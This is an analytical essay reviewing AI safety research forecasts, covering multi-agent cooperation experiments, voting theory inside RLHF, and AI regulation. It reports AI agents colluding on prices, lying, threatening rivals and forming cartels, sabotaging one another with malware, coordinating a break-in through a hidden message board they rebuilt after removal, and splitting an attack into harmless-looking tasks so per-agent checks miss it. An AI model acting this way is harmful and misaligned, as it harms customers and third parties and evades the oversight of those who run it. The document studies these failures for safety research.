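The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake forever, or 10 tons per agent, but the margin for error is small. If every agent takes 11 tons, the lake falls from 100 tons to 45 and grows back to only 90. At the same rate of fishing, it recovers to 70 tons after the second month and 30 after the third. In the fourth month, the agents try to take 55 tons and empty it.

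Each agent also has a reason to take too much. An agent that catches an extra ton keeps all of it. The lake is then two tons smaller the next month, but if the five agents share that loss equally, each loses only 0.4 tons.

Piatti and colleagues also told the same story about shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners polluting a river. The arithmetic of regrowth was identical. They ran each model five times in each scenario, and only five models ever kept a resource going for the full year:

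| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The differences between the columns are more worrying than the low averages. GPT-4-turbo saved the lake in all five runs but never saved the pasture. The pasture may be harder because the agents have to keep track of sheep as well as grass, but a group that understood the principle should have saved both. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

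The average survival time rose by four months when one added sentence told the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku went from failing every run to succeeding in all five. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their choices on the group. That is plausible, but the added sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which was most of what they needed to work out.

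In the experiment closest to Critch's exception, a newcomer joined after three months with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. GPT-4o's survival rate across the three scenarios fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but a group can't rely on this if the newcomer belongs to someone else and has been told to ignore them.

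### Newer models and harder lakes

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery. Every agent needed seven tons a month. An agent that caught less had to use its savings, and dropped out permanently when they ran out. Together, the five agents needed 35 tons a month, well below the sustainable 50, but all five avoided starvation for 12 months in only 52.5% of runs.

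This is almost the same as GPT-4o's 53% in 2024, but the two figures aren't comparable because the newer game is harder and several of the newer models are small and cheap. The newer result still suggests that two years of general progress hadn't made cooperation automatic.

In other runs, the agents could write their own fishing laws as short computer programs and vote on them. These groups avoided starvation 75% of the time, although the gain could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Making their own laws stopped helping when the lake shrank and could supply only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents. The agents often proposed laws to expel someone and then voted them down. Rehm also had models vote on different versions of one such law. It passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent that would have to leave, and 55% when the expulsion would only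 happen later. A group whose votes depend this much on how a law is presented would be easy to manipulate.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects. It raised the success rate in the shrunken lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every successful group had expelled somebody. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where everybody gains if all contribute but each player does better by contributing less.

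*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studied language-model agents that shared an energy reserve. In its main setting, players who cared only about their own long-term gain would have preserved the reserve. Agents that drained it were hurting themselves too, so selfishness doesn't always explain a failure to cooperate.

Some general methods for getting agents to coordinate do well in the original fishery. The agents in *Kant-Q* (2026) learned through reinforcement learning to each catch exactly 10 tons a month for a year. *Theory of Scene* (2026) had agents first work out how their roles and tasks overlapped, and in its example all five chose 10 tons without discussion. But the fishery makes coordination unusually easy because the agents are identical. The answer to "What if everyone did the same?" is obvious for five identical fishermen, but much less obvious for a fishing company, a village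 and a conservation charity.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sorted such failures into three kinds in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach a compromise that would have been better for them all. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check one another. The report also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, such as agents having different information or promises between them being hard to enforce.

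The classification is useful because a remedy for one failure can cause another. Agents that readily trust each other coordinate better but also collude more easily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company's own models failed in all three ways.

Some of the miscoordination happened because copies of one model tend to choose the same action at the same time. When agents shared a system that could run only a few jobs, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. In another experiment, groups of four had to choose between two options, and each member had information the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36% of the time, while a single agent given all the facts almost always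 chose it.

To study conflict, Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, killed one another's programs and wrote malware that copied itself. Newer models did better. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all. But Mythos 5 sometimes locked the other agents out before making peace.

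The collusion experiment used a simple market with three to eight agents as sellers. Each paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version of this market, customers buy from whoever is cheapest, so sellers undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

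Economists had found something similar with an older model. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents' prices settled above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices rose.

Pricing is the clearest case so far of the danger Critch had in mind. Each seller's agent does what its owner asked, and customers pay higher prices as a result. Competition law mainly forbids agreements, so if two agents only watch each other's prices, it is hard to say who broke the law. A better-aligned agent, in the narrow sense of serving its owner, might make the problem worse.

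Developers can make this behavior better or worse through training. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to protect Claude from hostile agents. The behavior disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, after the company removed the training responsible.

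### Agent teams in 2026

Anthropic's largest published team of agents worked on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote the first version in 11 days with direction from a researcher, and it ran to 13 million lines (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher's direction. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. Anthropic gave them a head start of 47 results from the first version.

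Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a monitor separately reviewed the team's actions. These controls limit the damage a team can do to the outside world, but they don't make its members cooperate better. The project also avoided the hardest kinds of failure because all 1,000 agents had the same goal and owner, and software could check the proof.

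*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) gave teams of AI agents two software projects (a system for prioritizing patients with possible sepsis and a news recommender) and ten consulting proposals to write. The teams behaved less safely than a single agent did. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which also happens in human groups. Agents in a team were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and when they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as somebody else's job.

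More capable models didn't clearly do better. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. Having the agents criticize each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help either. But Jones found two remedies that worked. One was to make a particular agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and the other was to have a coordinator write down the safety requirements for everyone. A company could adopt both immediately, with few resources.

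The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shared methods of attack on a hidden message board and began calling themselves a "swarm." According to Anderson, one agent decided to continue because its peers were doing it. OpenAI cleared the first board without noticing what it was, and the agents set it up again. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them too willing to defer to other agents. If that is right, training for teamwork helped cause the break-in.

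This incident supports both Critch and his critics. The agents seem to have found the board while already looking for ways to cheat, so individual misalignment probably came first and the group made it worse. OpenAI had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests.

A spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 fits Critch's view better. The hackers used Claude to split their attack into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other copies of Claude. Each copy carried out its task, but only someone who saw all the tasks together could see the harm. A safety check on one agent at a time is likely to miss this.

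### Capability grew faster than safety

Companies still test most models alone. In August 2026, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation, Vending Bench Arena, in the safety reports that companies publish with their models, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in calling the field neglected, but anybody can check those reports. Anthropic agrees about the underlying problem. It concluded that neither making agents more intelligent nor aligning each one is enough to make them coordinate well.

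If the neglect score fell steadily from 4 in 2020 to 0 in 2030, it would be 1.6 by the end of 2026. That seems about right for getting agents to finish a job together. A score of 3 is more realistic for getting them to do it safely, because most of the evidence comes from small games and the best remedies are only weeks old. Critch thought that most existential risk from AI would come from the complexity of multi-agent behavior and from people underestimating it. So a score of 0 makes sense only if he meant that the field as it existed in 2020 would need no more help, even if the problem it studies remained unsolved.

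The helpfulness score of 2 has held up better. Companies did build fleets of agents, and agents did collude against outsiders in experiments. However, language-model teams draw fairly little on the game-playing research of 2020, so that research probably did less harm than Critch feared, and less good. The work he made an exception for deserves a higher score. It has shown where teams fail and already produced some practical remedies. Much of it came from safety researchers or was funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which fits his doubt that the wider field would take up the subject on its own.

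Experiments that last a few hours can't test his larger fear, that machines will cooperate so well with one another that they gradually displace people, so nobody can yet judge whether it is justified.

### Experiments that would settle it

Companies could run every safety test twice before releasing a model, once with a single agent and once with a team, and publish the gap between the results. If that gap shrank from one generation of models to the next on tasks the developers hadn't trained for, safety would be catching up. The tests should last long enough for habits to spread between agents. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Sap and colleagues, shows one way to do this. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, a chat server and lasting memories.

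A better version of the fishery game would use agents from several companies, with different needs and private instructions from different owners. Researchers would change the story and the growth rate between runs, and wouldn't tell the agents the sustainable catch. Groups of people would play the same game for comparison. If the strongest models did as well as people in every version, Critch's forecast of 0 would start to look possible.

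The most informative experiment would test Critch's warning about collusion. Researchers would train agents to cooperate in the fishery, then have the same agents compete as sellers in a market. If the training prevented overfishing in more lakes but also raised prices, cooperation research would carry the risk Critch feared. The research would deserve a score far above 2 if the training protected the lakes without raising prices.

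## Social choice: do AI companies use methods for combining many people's views?

Critch gave computational social choice a helpfulness score of 7 and expected its neglect score to fall only from 5 in 2020 to 4 in 2030. He thought the field was more mature than research on fairness or interpretability, but far from ready for a world full of powerful AI. He hoped it would help define an "algorithmic social contract," the widely accepted principles that algorithms would have to follow when interacting with society.

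Social choice was a rather abstract topic for AI in 2020. Chatbots have made it concrete, because companies train them on ratings from people who disagree and have to combine those ratings into one set of scores. This is in effect a vote, whether or not the companies think of it that way, and theorists now understand it quite well. Companies have also begun to ask the public how their models should behave, but they still make the final decision themselves.

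### The voting rule inside RLHF

Suppose 100 people compare three answers to the same question. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives an answer two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
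| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins by 140 to 120, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning, the method used in RLHF, ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all the pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In the example, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to everybody's choices gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

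The error comes from giving each answer a single score that has to fit all its comparisons. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The average determines the order, so B ranks above A even though A wins most of their direct comparisons.

C therefore changes the result even though it has no chance of winning. If the company had shown people only A and B, A would have won. C might be a clumsier version of B, since everyone ranks it directly below B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues warned in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that such "clones" could be common in chatbot training, because a language model can easily produce several versions of one answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but somebody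 still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

The winner can also change if developers collect several opinions on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, as many do. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, A wins because it beats both of the others.

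B may be a reasonable winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. The Borda count tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable, which its critics say rewards blandness. A company could defend either choice, but only if it knows it is using a voting rule.

People can also manipulate the result. If 21 of A's supporters pretend to like B least, B falls to 119 points and A wins with 120. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but political campaigners might if a company invited the public to vote on how its chatbot discusses abortion. Switching to another rule doesn't fully solve this, because under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

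The "voters" can also be different goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs. A model trained on both kinds of ratings did so in 25.1%, because helpfulness could offset harm. The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. This reduced the figure to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only two points. The study is the most direct evidence that thinking about how to combine ratings can make a chatbot safer, although the researchers tested only reward models, not a chatbot trained with them.

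### Why there is no neutral way to count

Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately. They gave an example with 23 voters:

- 4 rank the options A, B, C
- 4 rank them A, C, B
- 9 rank them B, C, A
- 4 rank them C, A, B
- 2 rank them C, B, A

Three well-known rules produce three different winners from these ballots.

| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
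| Borda count | C | C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20 |
| Instant runoff | A | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | B | Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rule ignores the narrowest result, A's win over B |

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this difficulty is unavoidable. He wanted a rule that would produce a consistent ranking from any set of ballots, put A above B if everyone did, and order A and B based only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions let one person dictate the result. The Borda count fails the last condition, which is why C could decide the contest between A and B.

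Researchers have therefore asked which reasonable conditions, or "axioms," RLHF meets. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that it can fail even the weakest one. Even if every voter prefers one answer to another, the reward model can rank them in the opposite order.

The pure Borda count never ranks an answer below one that everyone considers worse. A real reward model can make this mistake because it calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so correcting one score changes others. If two answers differ only slightly in the features the model uses, training may get that pair wrong to fit many other comparisons better. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen with a broad family of training methods, at least for reward models that add up weighted features. They also designed a rule that always respects unanimous preferences,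 and that follows the majority on every pair whenever a reward model of this kind can.

Their proof shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common in commercial models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a more practical alternative, an algorithm that violated the two conditions less often than the standard method on both artificial and real preference data.

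### How much satisfaction a vote can lose

A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but hardly anything about how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for the majority but may leave poorer students unable to afford college.

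*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures such losses using distortion, a concept from voting theory. The paper scores each person's satisfaction with an answer from 0 to 1. Distortion is the highest achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that the training method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. The paper assumes that people make mistakes and choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in satisfaction multiplied by a number k. A larger k means more reliable choices. When k is 5, a person whose satisfaction is 1 with answer X and 0 with answer Y picks X more than 99% of the time.

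Suppose that information about the grant is worth 1 to the tenth of students who need the grant and nothing to the rest. A different answer is worth 0.05 to the rest and nothing to that tenth. Nearly all of the students who need the grant choose the information about it, but 56% of the others choose the alternative. The alternative therefore wins about 50.7% of all comparisons, although its average value is 0.045, compared with 0.1 for the grant information. Choosing the winner of the vote loses more than half of the available satisfaction.

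Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss is inevitable. If each person makes only one comparison, the distortion of any method is at least

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

When k is 5, this is about 2.5, so for some populations even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable satisfaction. When k is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best method's. It can be far worse when developers require the model to stay close to its original version, as they usually do.

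The best method by this standard is Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use the single score. It looks for a mixture of answers that would win or tie an average head-to-head vote against any other mixture. If 60 people ranked the answers A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A, it would always choose A. But it would still omit the grant information, because it follows the majority when there are only two answers.

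Asking people better questions may therefore help more than improving how their answers are combined. An even split between A and B can mean that everyone is indifferent, or that there are two camps that each strongly dislike the other's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each person for a second comparison can be enough to tell such cases apart, given some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time someone takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel.

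These figures are all for worst cases, and nobody has measured how much satisfaction a commercial chatbot loses this way. The results also apply most directly to opinions. The method of pooling ratings matters less as companies train more on automatic checks and written principles, which makes the choice of who writes the principles more important.

### Asking the public

In May 2023, OpenAI launched a program called Democratic Inputs to AI, which offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways to set rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tested methods of discussion and voting, and in early 2024 OpenAI set up a team to continue the work. The grants paid for prototypes and did not give anyone outside the company power over its models.

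Later in 2023, Anthropic went further and trained a model on principles from the public. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, whose researchers co-wrote the resulting paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). The team recruited 1,002 American adults who had at least heard of generative AI and were representative in age, gender, income and region. The participants suggested rules for a chatbot on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

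The software sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 99% support in one group and 60% in the other scores only 0.59, even if the first group is much larger. They kept statements that scored above about 0.72, which prevented a majority from outvoting a minority. This is a real use of social choice, and a more careful one than RLHF, which combines people's preferences unintentionally.

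About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution were also in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias than the standard model in all nine categories tested, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Raters slightly favored the standard model on harmlessness. When asked whether the Moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

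Huang and colleagues made many of the important decisions themselves. They removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant, such as a rule that AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no way to do. This left 275 statements. They then set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as Anthropic's did. They were open about these choices, and some were unavoidable, but each gave the company's researchers some influence over what was presented as the public's view.

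The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, uses AI to help people agree, reversing the usual relationship between AI and social choice. Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that might express a shared position. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it. In trials with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The questions were about public policy, so the results didn't determine how any AI system would behave.

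OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) was the most international of these projects on model behavior. It compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions were likely to differ. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

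The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most on political topics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker evidence of public support than it seems, because OpenAI had previously trained the reasoning model on data about human preferences. That training may partly explain the agreement, regardless of what the document said.

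By 2026 companies were consulting many more people, but not necessarily giving them more influence. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% of whom feared that people would lose their jobs to AI. The survey's stated aim is to understand public opinion, a much narrower aim than letting the public choose a model's principles.

### Who made the final decision

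Two of these projects slightly influenced models that people use. Anthropic said it had added one principle from the public constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI announced that it would make some of the changes to its Model Spec that participants' answers suggested. These should eventually affect ChatGPT, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as a guide for training and testing models. But OpenAI has not shown how much any model's behavior changed as a result.

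In both cases the company decided what to adopt and could ignore what participants said, so the consultation was closer to market research than to self-government. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety, products already under development and practical limits. It set some proposals aside and did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. There were good reasons for a review, partly because participants judged single conversations and couldn't see whether a permissive rule would make it easier to manipulate millions of voters.

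Both companies also focused on what people agreed on. Anthropic kept rules that were popular with both groups, and OpenAI left serious disagreements for future research. That was a sensible way to start, but social choice is most useful when people disagree and any decision will go against some of them.

So far this fits Christiano's expectations better than Critch's. Christiano thought existing institutions would do most of the governing of AI, and here ordinary companies took advice and then made their own decisions.

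### Governing many AI systems at once

No company has yet used social choice to hold the combined behavior of many AI systems to account, which is what Critch most wanted. These projects on model behavior all concern how one company's model should answer its users. An economy full of models that each follow a popular constitution could still produce results that almost nobody wants.

In Anthropic's market experiment, each seller agent served its owner, and together the agents kept prices high. A public vote on how politely each agent should speak would not have changed that. People would have needed a way to set a limit on the overall outcome, a system to detect when the agents had exceeded it, and the authority to stop them.

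The closest recent research to this is probably Rehm's simulated fishery, in which agents wrote laws as short programs and voted on them. But those agents governed themselves, whereas Critch wanted algorithms that keep machines accountable to people. Conitzer and colleagues recognized that separate AI systems for different groups might come into conflict. They suggested avoiding systems with competing goals where possible, which would be difficult now that rival companies and their customers run so many agents.

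Critch's forecast for the area's neglect looks about right. He predicted that social choice would become more popular as companies came under pressure to make decisions for society as a whole, and it did. Ge and colleagues counted nine independent papers connecting social choice with RLHF that appeared during the eight months they worked on theirs. A fall in neglect of only one point seems fair because most of the progress since 2020 has been on pooling opinions about one model, and very little has been on governing many.

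The helpfulness score of 7 is much too high for what people have done with the research so far, and a 3 would be closer. The research's clearest effects on released models are one principle about disability and some edits to a rulebook, neither of which has much to do with human extinction. Critch's score anticipated a future in which AI systems act too quickly for human institutions to supervise them, and it could still prove right if that happens.

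### What would settle the question

A company could show that it takes social choice seriously by committing to a vote's result before holding the vote. It would choose a question on which people are divided and publish it with the voting rule and the narrow safety grounds on which it could refuse the result. Unless those grounds applied, it would then train its next main model to follow the result. If several companies did this and accepted results they disliked, Critch would have been right that these methods can give society some control over AI.

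A company could also test whether the choice of voting rule matters in practice. It could train three copies of a model on the same ratings, one using the Borda count, one using majority labels and one using Nash learning. It would then ask a new group of people which answers they prefer and how much they care. If the copies gave nearly identical answers, the theory would be correct but not very important. If they often differed on medical, legal or political questions, the company would have to justify the rule it chose.

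Critch's larger claim needs a test with many agents. A panel of ordinary people could set limits for a simulated market, such as a maximum price or a minimum supply for poorer customers. In some runs an algorithm would monitor the whole market and enforce the limits, and in others human regulators would do so with ordinary tools. The agents should come from several companies and get faster from one run to the next. If the human regulators kept up, Christiano's confidence in existing institutions would look justified. If they fell behind and the algorithm still kept the market within the panel's limits, a score of 7 would no longer seem too high.

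## Accountability and fairness: did research make regulation possible?

Critch gave accountability a helpfulness score of 8 and fairness a 6, largely because he thought lawmakers seldom require what looks technologically impossible, so research can make a law more likely by showing that compliance is possible. The European Union and several US states have since passed enough AI law to test this. Most of the duties in those laws needed no new research. The main exception is testing models for dangerous abilities, which researchers worked on before lawmakers required it.

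### The objection from medical devices

Koen Holtman, the commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that such companies already have to document every step of development and quality control, even when their products contain AI. A regulator can audit the documents and keep the product off the market if the process wasn't good enough. Holtman saw no technical barrier to treating developers of other powerful AI systems the same way. He therefore rated interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did.

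Critch's own comparison with drug companies supports Holtman's case. In 2020, a government could have required AI companies to hold licenses, follow standard safety procedures and undergo outside audits.

But in 2020 an auditor could have used a paper trail only to confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, not to judge whether the tests were any good. An auditor of medical equipment can compare a company's results with accepted safety standards, but nobody then had an accepted test for whether a language model could help someone build a weapon.

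Critch also claimed only that a technical area "often" needs some progress before lawmakers can act on it, so a few laws that needed no research don't refute him. Evaluating his claim requires looking at which legal duties did need research and how important those duties are.

### What the laws require

| Law | Main duties for AI developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most advanced models, also risk assessment, testing and incident reports | Enforceable since August 2026 |
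| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Risk management, data quality, accuracy, human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
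| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The details of the New York and California laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits as the first any state has required of large frontier developers.

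The EU's rules for the most advanced models are the most demanding. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with them. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company writes a framework that defines risk levels and the safeguards each level requires. It also has to estimate when its models will reach the next level. Before releasing a model, the company assesses its risks, adds safeguards if the risks are too high, then reassesses them.

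The EU can impose much larger fines than New York. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU can demand access to a model, order corrections and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

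Sorting the duties by what they depend on gives Holtman most of the list:

| Duty | Did it need new research? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
| Report serious incidents | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | No |
| Submit to independent audits | No, if auditors only check that the company kept its promises |
| Tell users they are talking to an AI system | No |
| Measure bias in hiring software | Hardly any |
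| Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | Yes |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Yes |

The procedural duties still address one of Critch's complaints, that a company could build almost anything in a private laboratory without public rules. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Critch also expected rules on computing power, and both the EU and California now decide which developers have the heaviest duties by how much computing power was used to train their models.

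### Dangerous-capability tests came before the law

To test a model for a dangerous ability, evaluators choose a harmful outcome and break it into the tasks it would require. They give the model suitable tools, help it do as well as it can, and compare its results with a level they consider dangerous. Early in 2023, the group now called METR, then part of a nonprofit founded by Christiano, tested GPT-4 this way before its release. It checked whether the model could copy itself to new computers, obtain money and avoid being shut down. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at this.

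Companies then turned such tests into policy. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to strengthen its safeguards before those abilities passed certain levels. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, that November. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. The EU code and California's law followed in 2025. The California law requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model has potentially catastrophic abilities.

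This is close to the sequence Critch described, since the first tests came before any law required them and several companies had adopted them voluntarily. The order of events doesn't prove that the tests caused the laws, because ChatGPT had alarmed lawmakers at about the same time. But without the tests, the laws would probably have required much vaguer promises.

Most of the people who did this work were safety researchers. The examples of good accountability research that Critch listed in 2020 were largely about explanations, blame and legal responsibility. Capability tests fit his definition of the area because they make it easier to hold a company responsible, but someone who joined the field by following his reading list would not have worked on them.

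### Laws that did not wait for the science

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them with methods that reflect the state of the art. This wording lets lawmakers require testing before researchers have finished working out how to do it, because the duty becomes stricter as the methods improve. The code's safety chapter acknowledges that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge."

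It also allows for the field's immaturity. Companies must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists exemptions for models that are similarly safe to one already shown to comply and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The rule can therefore exist despite a shortage of expertise, though the shortage can excuse a company from following it.

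The EU passed its rules on high-risk uses of AI before the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were ready. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications or scores applicants for credit among these uses. The Act became law in August 2024, but the standards were still not ready in 2025, so the EU postponed the rules. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

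So the missing technical work didn't stop lawmakers from passing the rules, but it helped delay their application. This only partly supports a weaker version of Critch's claim, because writing standards is mostly committee work, and the European Commission also blamed delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that would check products.

### When politics is the obstacle

The history of independent audits is harder for Critch to explain. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the audits, and Illinois then required them in 2026. No breakthrough in auditing explains these changes. (Newsom did say that regulation should rest on evidence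 about what AI systems can do, which is the kind of evidence capability tests provide.)

Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 raise the same issue. In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also proposed letting the government block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of these proposals need legal authority more than new technology. The power to block training depends most on research, since a government would need good evidence that a particular training run was too dangerous.

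According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture." Filan had raised the same danger in 2020, and it has nothing to do with whether companies could comply. Better tests would not remove that danger, although they might make it easier to write rules that don't simply favor the largest companies.

Enforcement also depends on money and staff. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the EU's AI safety unit. Shortly before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. The drafters had also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the heaviest duties, and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the EU's computing threshold.

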